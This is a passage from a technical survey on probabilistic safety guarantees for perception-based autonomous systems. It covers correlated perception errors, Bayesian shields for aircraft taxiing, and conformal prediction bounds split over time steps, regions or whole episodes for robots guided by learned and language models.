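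A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each miss moves the aircraft one position away from the centreline, and each correct answer moves it one position back until it reaches the line. It starts on the line, and the third position out is off the taxiway. The engineer photographs the taxiway at random times and finds that, at every position, 5% of the pictures have glare, which always causes a miss. If glare is drawn independently at each step, the chance of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps is only about 0.35%, because three misses must come close together.

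We now add one variable to the state, "glare" or "no glare". Glare continues to the next step with probability 80%, so it lasts five steps on average. It begins with probability 1.05% at each step without glare, which keeps its overall share of steps at 5%. The confusion matrix is the same as before, but the chance of leaving the taxiway is now about 19%. If any glare instead lasted for the whole run, the chance would be 5%.

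If a single miss were enough to cause a failure, lasting glare would instead lower the risk from 79% to 30%, as runs of misses did in the kitchen task. A confusion matrix alone therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the risk. *The missing link* describes a hazard that requires several errors. A car repeatedly gets the position of an oncoming vehicle wrong, so it misjudges the vehicle's speed and turns in front of it.

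The same assumption affects a safeguard that Păsăreanu and colleagues added. A check on the network's internal activity rejects 17.9% of images. After each rejection the system takes another picture, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. Since the model treats every picture as an independent draw, it gives ten straight rejections a probability of 0.179^10, or about 3 in 100 million. The true probability could be higher, because if the sun caused the first rejection, it may well cause the next nine.

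In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) added one lasting cause of error, lighting, to the TaxiNet model. They split the images by lighting and built a separate confusion matrix for each group. The network's heading estimate was right for 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. The table gives the chance of failure over 40 steps for an aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead with a probability of at least 90%.

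| Lighting | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn again at every step | 30.7% |

In this case the model without memory gets the average about right. The network's overall heading accuracy of 70% implies that about 57% of the images are dark. If 57% of runs took place entirely in the dark and the rest in bright light, about 33% would fail, close to the 30.7% in the last row. But the risk on any one run depends on the light, and an airport that used the system only at night would face a 55% risk of failure.

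When the order of light and dark is unknown, Watson and colleagues offer a bound like the one for perfect perception. The engineer looks for a condition on the aircraft's starting state under which every 20-step stretch, bright or dark, fails with probability at most ε. If the condition holds again at the end of each successful stretch, the probability of a failure in k stretches, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. Within a stretch, the model draws a new error at every step, so it would not account for a puddle that misleads the network for ten steps in a row.

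### Using the history of observations

The conformal shield uses only the latest image, although earlier images and commands also provide evidence about where the aircraft is. It also treats all the states in a set alike, even when some are much less likely than others. Scarbro and Mangal's shield addresses both limitations by maintaining a belief, a probability for each state, which it updates by Bayes' rule after every command and network output. A Markov model in which the controller chooses commands but cannot directly observe the true state is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

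Because the network's error rates come from limited data, the shield uses a confidence interval for each entry of the confusion matrix. It therefore tracks a range of beliefs instead of a single one. In an example from the paper, the belief in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives an output that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible new belief in state 1 is

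0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54,

and the highest, by the same rule, is 0.87. The shield permits a command only if, under every belief in the range, the command is acceptable with probability at least β. If a command is acceptable only in state 1, the shield permits it for β = 0.5 and blocks it for β = 0.6.

This leads to the guarantee for whole runs that the conformal shield lacks. Suppose an acceptable command keeps the aircraft safe for one step with probability at least γ. Given any history, a permitted command is acceptable with probability at least β, so the aircraft survives the step with probability at least βγ, and

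P(safe for K steps) ≥ (βγ)^K.

The bound holds whenever the true error rates lie within the intervals, which happens with a confidence the user chooses in advance. It also holds under closed-loop shift, because the probability of each output *given* the true state does not depend on how often the aircraft visits that state.

The bound falls quickly as the run gets longer. In the TaxiNet tests γ was 1, and with β = 0.95 the bound for 20 steps is 0.95^20, or 36%. In simulation, 66% of runs avoided failure at this setting. Guaranteeing 95% over 20 steps would require a β of at least 0.9974, far above any value in the tests. A stricter threshold also leaves the shield with no permissible command more often.

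On the images from the 2025 study, the new shield failed in 32% of runs, got stuck in 46% and finished 22%. A simpler version that tracks a single belief and has no such guarantee failed in 47% but finished 38%. The conformal shield could fail less often than either, but only by getting stuck in most runs. The full method was also much slower, taking 83 milliseconds per step for TaxiNet compared with about 9 microseconds for the single-belief version, and it was impractical for two larger test problems with 82 and 344 states.

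The intervals also allow the error rates to change from step to step, but only within the intervals. In the glare example, the chance of a miss rises from 5% to 80% after a miss, far outside any interval that a large set of random pictures would give. Bayes' rule then makes the belief more wrong with each repeated error, because it counts each one as new evidence. Suppose a shield with a single belief considers "straight" and "right" equally likely, and the network outputs "straight" five times while the aircraft points right throughout. With the TaxiNet probabilities above, the belief in "straight" rises to 64% after the first output and 95% after the fifth. If the same reflection caused all five outputs, the last four add no information, so the belief should have stayed at 64%. An engineer could add glare to the hidden state so that the shield tracks it too, but would need labelled image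 sequences to measure how long glare lasts.

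## Dividing the error budget over time steps or over regions

The taxiway calculations need a short list of possible states, which isn't available for a robot crossing a crowded square because positions and speeds vary continuously. Its engineer can still limit a learned model's errors over a whole run by treating the accepted episode miss rate δ as a budget. The simplest method divides this budget equally among the time steps. Later methods give each run a single score, or divide the budget among regions instead of time steps.

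### An equal share for every step

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) presents a planner for a robot moving among pedestrians. A recurrent neural network predicts the pedestrians' positions at each of the next T steps. The researchers run it on n recorded scenes and measure the prediction error at each step. From the n errors at step t, split conformal prediction computes a radius C_t that the error in a new scene exceeds with probability at most δ/T. By the union bound, the errors at all T steps stay within their radii with probability at least 1 − δ.

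The planner keeps the robot at least the required safety distance plus C_t away from each predicted position. If the forecast is wrong by at most C_t, the true distance is still large enough.

Lindemann and colleagues replan at every step and carry out only the first command of each plan. If the robot planned its whole path at the start and never revised it, the radii for late steps might leave no path at all, because forecasts of the distant future are poor. With replanning, safety depends on T forecasts that each look one step ahead, and the same union bound covers them. The theorem requires that a feasible plan exist at every step and that the robot's motion not change how people walk. The researchers concede that the robot may change people's behaviour if it gets too close, which would be a closed-loop shift.

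Splitting the budget pushes each threshold further into the tail of the recorded errors. The table shows this for δ = 5% and 2,000 calibration scenes, the number used in the paper's first experiment. The last three columns are illustrative and assume that a single step would need a radius of 20 centimetres and that errors have the same distribution at every step. For the power law, the chance that an error exceeds a given distance is inversely proportional to the square of that distance.

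| Steps T | Miss rate per step | Threshold among the 2,000 sorted errors | Radius, normal errors | Radius, exponential errors | Radius, power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1,901st | 20 cm | 20 cm | 20 cm |
| 5 | 1% | 1,981st | 26 cm | 31 cm | 45 cm |
| 20 | 0.25% | 1,996th | 31 cm | 40 cm | 89 cm |
| 100 | 0.05% | 2,000th | 36 cm | 51 cm | 200 cm |

With more than 100 steps, 2,000 scenes are too few to give a finite radius. How much the radius grows with the horizon depends mostly on how often the model makes very large errors.

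In a simulation with three pedestrians and T = 20, all the radii held in 498 of 500 test scenes, or 99.6%, against a target of 95%. In a driving simulator, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians, and one run in 100 violated the safety constraint. The researchers compare this with a limit of 5%, but because they had limited data, they calibrated each of a run's 60 planning steps at δ/30, which makes the union bound for the whole run 10%. They also let the planner relax the constraint when necessary, which the theorem does not allow, so the proof does not account for this encouraging result.

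### One score for the whole path

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid dividing the budget. They give each recorded path a single score,

R = max(w_1R_1, …, w_TR_T),

where R_t is the error at step t and w_t is a weight. Ordinary split conformal prediction, with the full miss rate δ, then sets a threshold C on this score. A new path has R ≤ C exactly when R_t ≤ C/w_t at every step, so all the radii C/w_t hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

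The rank argument compares only whole paths, as it did with whole kitchen episodes, so the errors within a path may depend on one another in any way. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) proves both this guarantee and the union bound. The union bound also holds under any dependence, but it counts repeated misses on one path separately. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) applies the whole-path argument to errors in a robot's estimate of its own state, and its guarantee covers all sampling times at once.

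With equal weights, every step gets the same radius, and the late steps mostly determine it because forecasts get worse with time. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) found such regions especially conservative. Cleaveland and colleagues instead choose weights that minimise the 1 − δ quantile of R on a separate set of recordings. The weights must sum to 1, or the optimiser could set them all to zero. The recordings must be separate so that the calibration scores stay exchangeable with the score of a new path.

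The exact optimisation uses a yes-or-no variable for every step of every recording to mark which weighted error is the largest. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that they can drop these variables and require only that R be at least as large as each weighted error. The optimal value stays the same, since a larger R never helps. In their pedestrian test, dropping the variables reduced the average solving time from 0.53 to 0.21 seconds.

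Their objective also favours some steps over others. Since the weights sum to 1, C equals 1 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the radii. Minimising C therefore minimises the harmonic mean of the radii, which depends mostly on the smallest ones. The radius at a late step can stay large if that allows smaller radii at early steps.

### Nine paths and three steps

Suppose an engineer has nine calibration paths and wants to forecast three steps with δ = 30%, a high value that keeps the example short. She measures errors in centimetres. From earlier recordings, she expects errors to grow in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, so she chooses the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The weights need not sum to 1, because multiplying them all by the same positive number does not change the radii.

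| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Largest weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 12 | 4.5 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 18 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| D | 7 | 10 | 24 | 8 |
| E | 8 | 18 | 21 | 9 |
| F | 10 | 16 | 27 | 10 |
| G | 9 | 22 | 30 | 11 |
| H | 14 | 32 | 48 | 16 |
| I | 20 | 36 | 66 | 22 |

The union bound allows a 10% miss rate per step, so the threshold at each step is the ⌈10 × 0.9⌉ = 9th smallest error, which gives radii of 20, 36 and 66. The weighted score uses the whole 30% at once, so its threshold is the ⌈10 × 0.7⌉ = 7th smallest score, which is 11. This gives radii of 11, 22 and 33. With equal weights, the radius at every step would be 30, the seventh smallest of the paths' largest errors. That is larger than the union bound's radius of 20 at the first step, where the forecast is best.

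All three union-bound radii come from path I. If the path with the largest error at one step always has the largest error at the others, a new path exceeds these radii with probability 1/10, below the 3/10 the user asked for. The weighted method has a miss rate of exactly 3/10.

Real errors cluster in much the same way. Cleaveland and colleagues forecast simulated pedestrians for 20 steps with δ = 5% and 646 calibration paths, 50 of which they used to choose the weights. Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, 95.6% of new paths stayed within the weighted radii at every step, compared with 99.5% for the union bound. At this sample size, each union-bound threshold is the largest calibration error at its time step. If the union bound used all 646 paths, a new path would exceed each threshold with probability 1/647, for an average of 20/647, or about 0.03, misses per path. But only 0.55%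 of paths had any miss, so those paths had about six misses each.

For the altitude of a simulated F16 fighter jet over 25 steps, coverage was 95.3% with the weighted score and 99.3% with the union bound. The weighted regions were smaller in both tests, but the reduction was greater for the pedestrians. The researchers attribute this to the longer tails of the pedestrian errors, which is consistent with the table of radii above.

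Choosing the weights uses up calibration data. Reserving 400 of the 1,000 F16 calibration paths for the weights, instead of 100, made the regions slightly smaller but raised the standard deviation of coverage across splits from 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points.

### Both bounds on a learned model of motion

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods to verify controllers for robots with unknown dynamics. A neural network trained to predict the next state is applied repeatedly from a known starting state. Conformal prediction gives the radius of a region around each predicted state. If none of these regions touches an unsafe state within K steps, the starting state passes.

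The researchers check N random starting states and let p be the fraction that pass. They then derive

P(safe for K steps) ≥ (p − √(ln(2/ε)/(2N))) · (1 − δ) · (1 − ε),

where ε is the accepted chance that the sample of starting states is misleading. The square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average. With the paper's values, N = 2,000, δ = 10% and ε = 5%, the bound is at most 82.9%, even if every starting state passes.

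The theorem assumes that conformal coverage holds for every fixed starting state, whereas standard conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over starting states. The composition inequality needs only the average guarantee. An unsafe run must either start from a state that fails the check or leave its conformal regions. If all 2,000 sampled states pass, then with 95% confidence at most 3% of all starting states fail. On average over calibration sets, at most 10% of runs leave their regions. Together, these limits allow at most 13% of runs to be unsafe, slightly better than the theorem's bound.

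Ma and colleagues trained the controller and the motion model to keep the conformal regions small and away from unsafe states. They tested seven tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, following a lane and flying a drone past obstacles, with 1,000 calibration paths for each. The weighted method used 100 of each task's paths to choose its weights. On the pole task, they could guarantee safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, while controllers from five existing methods had no useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Some of the existing drone controllers did as well as the new one, but only because the drone hardly moved.

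The two bounds gave nearly the same verified safety in most tasks, though the union bound did better for a drone moving in two dimensions. The researchers explain that their errors vary little over time, so the best weights are almost equal, and they treat equal weights as equivalent to the union bound. But the nine paths show that equal weighting and the union bound are different methods, so equal weights cannot fully explain the agreement. Part of the reason may be that the check records only whether a region touches an unsafe state, so a path that stays well clear passes with either set of radii.

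### Spending the budget on places

Forecasts usually get worse further into the future, but a camera's errors may depend more on where the robot is. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) therefore divide the possible states into J regions. For each recorded run, they take the largest perception error in each region. Conformal prediction turns these errors into a bound η_i for each region i, with a miss rate of δ/J.

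For a new run, let E_i be the event that the error exceeds η_i at some time while the robot is in region i. Then P(E_i) ≤ δ/J, and by the union bound

P(the error stays within the current region's bound at every step) ≥ 1 − δ.

The robot may spend any number of steps in a region, since the score already takes the largest error there. With δ = 5%, dividing the error budget equally over 90 steps requires at least 1,799 calibration runs, while dividing it equally over seven regions requires at least 139 runs through each region.

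A reachability analysis then uses these bounds to compute, for each step, a set containing every state the robot could be in if the perception errors stay within their bounds. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the robot is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The recordings come from the controller that the researchers verify, and the analysis does not change that controller, so the calibration causes no closed-loop shift.

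The boundaries between regions strongly affect the result. Waite and colleagues search for good boundaries with a genetic algorithm. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extends the search to several dimensions and unequal shares of the budget. The algorithm starts with 1,000 random partitions. In each of 100 generations, it keeps the better half and replaces the rest by combining the boundaries and budget shares of two good partitions and altering some at random. A partition scores well if the error bounds are small where the robot spends most of its time, and above all early in the run, because uncertainty accumulates in the later sets. If a region has too few recorded runs for its share of the budget, its bound is infinite and the algorithm almost always discards the partition.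 The final bounds come from separate recordings, so a poor search makes the sets larger but does not invalidate the guarantee.

### A mountain car and a racing car

Both papers test the method on the mountain car, a simulated car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must first roll up the opposite slope to gain momentum. A neural network estimates the car's position from blurred images, and its errors vary strongly with position. Geng and colleagues used 500 recorded runs to choose the regions, 1,500 for calibration and 2,000 for testing, with δ = 5%. The table shows their results for equal budget shares and for the best of four versions of the weighted score by time step. Widths are in the simulator's units of position, in which the track is 1.8 long.

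| Error bounds | Sum of set widths over 90 steps | Largest set width | Hours of computation | Test runs within the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions | 9.85 | 0.456 | 116 | 95.1% |
| Three regions | 6.07 | 0.203 | 100 | 95.3% |
| Four regions | 5.27 | 0.168 | 107 | 95.4% |
| Seven regions | 4.36 | 0.115 | 256 | 95.2% |
| Weights by time step | 5.51 | 0.177 | 48 | 94.2% |

Using seven regions reduced the largest width by about a third compared with using weights by time step. Waite and colleagues reported a reduction of about half, but they computed their time-step weights from only 100 runs. The extension used 200, which improved this baseline. Unequal budget shares helped slightly in most settings, but not with seven regions.

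The second test by Geng and colleagues simulates a one-tenth-scale racing car turning a corner in a hallway. A neural network reads 21 laser distance measurements, and a particle filter combines its estimates over time. Most of the large errors occur near the corner. With nine regions, the reachable sets covered a total area of 2.456 square metres, compared with 2.469 for the best weights by time step. The verified distance to the nearest wall was 21.0 centimetres with nine regions, at most 20.0 with the time-based method, and under 17 with four regions.

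The advantage is therefore much smaller than for the mountain car. One likely reason is that the racing car always starts in the same small area and drives with a constant throttle. It reaches the corner at nearly the same time in every run, so weights by time step can capture most of the difference between places. Regions should help most when runs reach the same difficult place at different times. Forecast error grows with the distance into the future, so time steps are the more natural division for forecasts.

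### The price of more regions

Each additional region reduces the average share of the error budget. Geng and colleagues also calibrate each region using only the runs that enter it, so the bounds for rarely entered regions can become large or infinite. This calibration is stricter than the theorem requires. A run that never enters a region cannot have an error there, so an engineer could count its score as zero. If only a tenth of runs enter a region and its share of the budget is 1%, counting those zeros means the bound needs to cover only about 90% of the runs that enter, instead of 99%. The stricter calibration may partly explain why 97.5% of the racing car's test runs stayed within the nine-region bounds, above the target of 95%.

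More regions do not help if their boundaries are in the wrong places. When Waite and colleagues divided the mountain car's track into equal parts, the largest set was more than twice as wide with five regions as with four.

Dividing the error budget over regions also requires more computation. When the set of possible states crosses a boundary, the program must follow the part on each side separately, because different error bounds apply. These branches can multiply at every step, and a controller that switches abruptly creates more. Geng and colleagues limit the number of branches by merging similar ones into a larger set. For the racing car, lowering the limit from 300 to 25 branches per step cut the computation from 213 to 49 hours, but also reduced the verified distance to the wall from 21 to 9 centimetres. With a limit of 50, the computation took 74 hours and the verified distance was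 20 centimetres.

A safety filter running on the robot has only an estimate of the state, so it may use the wrong region's bound. Suganda and Hu select the region from the estimated state. For this to be valid, the calibration must also group the recordings by estimated state, or the filter must use the largest bound among all regions where the robot might be.

The union bound over regions can also be avoided. An engineer could multiply the worst error in each region by a weight and use the largest result as the score for the whole run, as Cleaveland and colleagues do with time steps. A single threshold would then hold for all regions at the full miss rate δ. Geng and colleagues suggest this as future work. The error budget would no longer need to be divided, but the reachability analysis would still branch at every boundary.

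## Language-guided robots: calibrating the worst query of each episode

When a language model plans for a robot, it chooses among a few possible next actions instead of forecasting a position. A task still takes several queries, and each action affects what the robot sees at the next query. In 2023, Ren and colleagues handled this dependence by giving each calibration episode the score of its worst step. Later systems use the same idea for robots that follow directions through a building or search a home for an object.

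### A planner that asks for help

Ren and colleagues' system, KnowNo, uses a language model to propose four possible next actions at each step, based on a description of the scene and the user's instruction. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and prompts the model to pick the correct one. The probability the model assigns to each option's letter, from A to E, is its confidence in that option. The robot keeps every option whose confidence is high enough. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose. A miss is a step at which the correct action is not among the remaining options.

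The calibration examples are whole tasks in which the robot takes the correct action at every step. Suppose a task has three steps, and the model's confidence in the correct action is 0.9, 0.35 and 0.7. The nonconformity scores are 0.1, 0.65 and 0.3, and the episode's score is the largest, 0.65. Split conformal prediction computes one threshold q from n such episode scores and the episode miss rate δ. At every step of a new task, the robot keeps the options with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

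### Why one threshold covers every step

Let S_new be the worst score in the new episode. If the episodes are exchangeable, the rank argument for single queries applies to the episode scores too, so

P(S_new ≤ q) ≥ 1 − δ.

The largest score in an episode is at most q exactly when every score in the episode is at most q. So the probability that no step is a miss is at least 1 − δ.

As before, the steps may depend on one another in any way. The episodes may also differ in length.

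The robot can apply the threshold at each step without knowing what comes later, because it has q before the task begins and keeps any option whose confidence is at least 1 − q. With five options at each of three steps, there are 125 possible plans. If the robot keeps one, two and one options at the three steps, it has kept two plans, which are exactly the plans whose lowest confidence is at least 1 − q. If plans were scored by their average confidence instead, the robot could not decide at the first step whether to keep an unlikely action, because later actions with high confidence could still give the plan a good average.

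### How help keeps the guarantee valid

The calibration tasks contain only correct actions, but a robot at work can make mistakes and reach situations that those tasks never included. Ren and colleagues address this in their proof by following the robot step by step. The robot starts in the same kind of situation as in the calibration tasks. If the correct action is the only one left, the robot performs it, and if several are left, the person picks the correct one. Either way, the robot's next query is one that follows a correct action. The robot can therefore leave the calibrated path only after a miss, and the probability that a task contains a miss is at most δ.

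This requires the person to answer correctly every time. If several actions are acceptable, the person must choose whichever of them the model is most confident in, because the calibration followed that choice. Completing the task also requires a correct text description of the scene and a robot that can carry out the action.

The researchers tested this on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, which the model knew only in part. They allowed a 25% failure rate. In 50 trials, the robot completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method, which adds options until their confidences reach a chosen total, asked at 72% of steps when tuned to a similar success rate. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model to produce fewer requests for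 help, then applies conformal prediction to the tuned model in the usual way.

### Following directions through a building

Feliren and colleagues use worst-step scores for robots that follow instructions such as "enter the second door". In their simulations, the robot moves between camera positions in scanned buildings. At each position, a trained policy assigns a probability to every neighbouring position and to stopping. Their method, Episode-Normalized Conformal Prediction (ENCP), leaves the policy unchanged and returns a set of possible actions.

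The usual shortcut is to pool all the labelled steps and treat each as a separate calibration example, but pooled steps are generally not exchangeable. This is because the steps of one route share an instruction and a history, long routes contribute more steps than short ones, and each action determines what the robot sees next.

ENCP also adjusts the scores for the policy's confidence. If s is an action's ordinary score and p_max is the probability of the policy's first choice, the adjusted score is

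s/(2 − p_max).

The divisor is near 1 when the policy is almost certain and approaches 2 when the policy spreads its probability over many actions, so confident errors get higher scores. At a new step, the robot keeps every action with an ordinary score of at most q(2 − p_max). Suppose the ordinary score is one minus the action's probability, and q = 0.6. If the first choice has a probability of 0.95, the robot keeps only actions with a probability of at least 0.37, which leaves just the first choice. If the first choice has a probability of 0.5, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.10.

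Each episode's score is the worst adjusted score on its route. Because the adjustment is a fixed rule, the proof above applies, and Feliren and colleagues state as a theorem that the sets contain the correct action at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. They also tried a small neural network that learns the adjustment from half of the calibration routes, but it made the sets larger for all four policies they tested without consistently improving coverage.

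### Step coverage and episode coverage

The four policies were DUET, HAMT and two versions of Recurrent VLN-BERT. Feliren and colleagues tested all four on Room-to-Room (R2R), a collection of walking directions, and two on REVERIE, where the robot must follow instructions to find an object. They report step coverage, the average share of a route's steps at which the set contains the correct action, and episode coverage, the share of routes with the correct action in the set at every step.

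To measure episode coverage when routes are exchangeable, as the theorem assumes, they repeatedly split one pool of routes at random into calibration and test routes. Averaged over 300 splits, episode coverage was within 0.0017 of the target for all six combinations of policy and dataset at all three miss rates. This confirms that the method works as the proof predicts, but only for routes that random splitting has made exchangeable.

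A robot in a new building has no such assurance. When the researchers calibrated on buildings used to train the policies and tested on new ones, episode coverage fell below the target in all six combinations except HAMT on REVERIE.

Step coverage in the new buildings looked much better. For DUET on R2R with a target of 90%, pooled calibration gave a step coverage of 85.4% with an average of 2.6 actions per set, while ENCP gave 96.5% with an average of 6.7. ENCP met the step coverage target in all 54 reported combinations of policy, dataset, score and miss rate, and pooled calibration met it in only 9.

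These results are compatible with the low episode coverage. If every route had six steps, a step coverage of 0.965 would mean an average of 0.21 misses per route. Episode coverage could be from 79%, if no route had more than one miss, to 96.5%, if every route with a miss had misses at all six steps.

The shortfall in step coverage probably comes more from the change of buildings than from pooling. With enough calibration routes, pooling gives about the right average over steps if new routes come from the same source, but here they came from other buildings. With a 30% miss rate, two of the three scores produced a pooled threshold of zero for DUET on R2R, so the sets contained only the policy's first choice. That choice must therefore have been correct at about 70% or more of the calibration steps, but it was correct at only 62% of steps in the new buildings. All nine cases in which pooled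 calibration met its target came from HAMT on REVERIE, which was also the only combination whose episode coverage held up in new buildings.

ENCP met the step targets in the new buildings partly because it is calibrated to a stricter target, which leaves some margin for harder routes. It does not always cover more steps at a similar set size. For HAMT on R2R with the simplest score, pooled calibration at a 10% target miss rate covered 88.3% of steps with 2.4 actions per set, while ENCP at a 30% target miss rate covered 82.5% with 2.3. The main advantage of calibrating on episodes is that δ refers to the whole route.

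One way to adapt to a new building would be to label the first few steps there. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extends the group-weighting method of Lee and colleagues to use a few labelled observations from a new group. But the guarantee covers only the next observation. It also assumes that observations within a group are independent draws from one distribution, which successive steps of a route are not.

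### One hard step sets the threshold

Because the worst step determines an episode's score, a policy that is nearly always right can still need very large sets. Suppose it is confidently wrong at 2% of steps, independently, and every route has six steps. Then 11.4% of routes contain a confident error. A threshold for 90% episode coverage may miss only 10% of routes, so it must cover some of these errors, whereas a pooled threshold for 90% of steps could miss them all.

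If the policy gives 99% to a wrong action and 0.5% to the correct one, the adjusted score is 0.995/1.01, or about 0.985. With a threshold that high, the robot keeps every available action at any step where its first choice has a probability of 98% or less. The threshold is the same at every step, so a few confusing doorways in the calibration routes make the sets larger in simple corridors too.

The same thing happens with forecasts. *Episode-Calibrated Action Prefixes from Robot-Object Graph Forecasts* (2026) calibrates a pushing robot's forecasts on the worst standardised error in each demonstration. The paper notes that the bounds widen whenever a single contact change is hard to forecast. When uncertain, the robot commits to fewer actions at a time, or to none.

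### Why asking for help can void the guarantee

Feliren and colleagues also simulated a robot that asks for help when its set is too large. DUET reached its goal on 71.2% of routes without help. When it asked about every set with more than eight actions, it succeeded on 91.1% of routes and asked at 32.3% of steps. When it asked about every set with more than one action, it succeeded on 98.8% of routes and asked at 68.7% of steps. The simulator itself provided the help, using complete information about the building, and its answers were always correct.

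The ENCP theorem does not cover these assisted routes. The policy chose its own actions in the calibration recordings, so help takes the robot off the kind of route recorded there. For example, the assisted robot continues down the corridor where the policy would have wandered into a bedroom, and it sees images that the recordings may not represent. In KnowNo, by contrast, help keeps the robot on the kind of path used for calibration, because the calibration tasks follow the correct actions. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies the same kind of shift outside robotics, for example when predictions affect who receives care.

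Another weakness of a size limit of eight is that the robot takes its first choice without asking when the set contains two to eight actions. The correct action may be in the set while the robot takes a different one, so even perfect coverage would not ensure that the robot reaches the goal.

### Searching a home without help

A robot can also do without a helper if it can undo its mistakes. *CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents CPNav, a system that searches an unfamiliar home for an object such as a chair or a bed. (By contrast, *CovNav* (2026), another object-search system, calibrates on single queries about whether the goal is likely to be near a given object.) At each stop, software proposes several motions that avoid collisions. The system queries a vision-language model twice, once to find out whether the goal is visible and how promising the view is, and once to get a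 score for each motion. The robot multiplies each motion's score by the view's score and discards the motion if the product is below a threshold. It remembers untried motions and returns to them when a branch leads nowhere.

A home may have several routes to the goal, and the robot needs to keep only one. In each calibration episode, the software therefore picks the route whose lowest motion score is highest. If the motions on one route score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and those on another score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, it picks the first because its lowest score is 0.3 rather than 0.1. The episode's nonconformity score is then 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Conformal prediction uses these episode scores to set a threshold at which the robot keeps every motion on the best route with probability at least 1 − δ.

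The goal-reaching proposition adds that a robot that tries every remaining motion must eventually follow this route. It therefore reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − δ, under these assumptions:

| Assumption | How it can fail in CPNav |
|---|---|
| The proposed motions include a route to the goal | The planner discards motions shorter than 0.75 metres |
| New episodes are exchangeable with the calibration episodes | The calibration for the real robot used simulated homes |
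| The robot backtracks until it has tried every motion above the threshold | Turning back too early could leave a branch untried |
| The robot carries out each motion reliably | Its estimate of its position drifts as it backtracks |
| It has enough steps | The limit is 200 steps in simulation and 100 on the real robot |

The proof also requires the vision-language model to recognise the goal and not stop the robot at the wrong object first, an assumption missing from the proposition. In addition, the planner removes motions that lead mostly into explored areas, so an earlier detour could make it remove a motion that belonged to the best route during calibration.

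Chen and colleagues calibrated on 500 episodes. They tested the system on 200 episodes from each of two collections of scanned buildings, HM3D and MP3D, and in 24 trials with a small wheeled robot in two apartments.

| Test | Guaranteed success rate if the assumptions hold | Success without calibration | Success with CPNav |
|---|---|---|---|
| HM3D | 70% | 81.0% | 86.0% |
| MP3D | 70% | 68.5% | 77.0% |
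| Real apartments | 55% | 66.7% | 83.3% |

CPNav did better in all three tests, although by only four successful trials in the apartments. The guarantee explains little of this improvement, since the uncalibrated robot already exceeded the guaranteed rate in two tests and nearly reached it in the third. With unlimited steps, a robot that discarded nothing and tried every motion would find the goal with probability 1 under the other assumptions. The threshold shortens the search but can only lower that probability, by at most δ.

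CPNav should therefore help most when the robot can take only a few steps. On HM3D, it raised the success rate from 60.3% to 73.0% with a 50-step limit and from 81.0% to 86.0% with a 200-step limit. Its searches were still long, averaging 29.2 metres per episode on HM3D, compared with 17.6 metres for STRIVE, a competing system that succeeded in 82.5% of episodes.

A robot that takes a wrong turn in a search loses time but can still go back, whereas backtracking doesn't help once a cup has spilled over a laptop.

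### From choosing actions to extracting constraints

The proof for worst-step scores also applies to a constraint extractor, as in the calibration on whole kitchen episodes. The method is easiest to use with a finite list of candidate constraints, which could come from the predefined templates in *From Words to Safety* or from the pairs of objects and spatial relationships in the kitchen system of Brunke and colleagues.

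KnowNo scores each step by the most confident acceptable option, because a robot needs only one acceptable action. A safety filter needs every true constraint, so its score must account for all of them. Suppose a cup must not pass over a laptop or a telephone, and the extractor's confidences over three queries are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.85 for the laptop and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 for the telephone. KnowNo's rule would use only the laptop's confidences and give the episode a score of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the threshold were also 0.3, the answers would omit the telephone every time. A filter's score should use the lowest confidence over all true constraints and all queries, which gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

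Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) use this stricter score for a different purpose in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their vision-language model predicts which of several candidate motions would fulfil an instruction. The prediction set must include all the suitable motions so that the robot can ask which one the user meant. They calibrated on 80 sequences of two or three queries. In tests on 40 examples per task, in simulation and on a real arm, the sets reached the 85% coverage target.

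A safety filter has an advantage over these planners because it can enforce all the constraints in an answer at once, whereas a planner must ask for help when more than one action remains. False constraints make the robot avoid more objects without making an unsafe motion more likely, as long as some command still satisfies them all. The worst-step score can make this condition hard to meet. If the threshold has to cover a laptop that the extractor once gave a confidence of 0.05, the robot must avoid every object with a confidence of at least 0.05 throughout every task.

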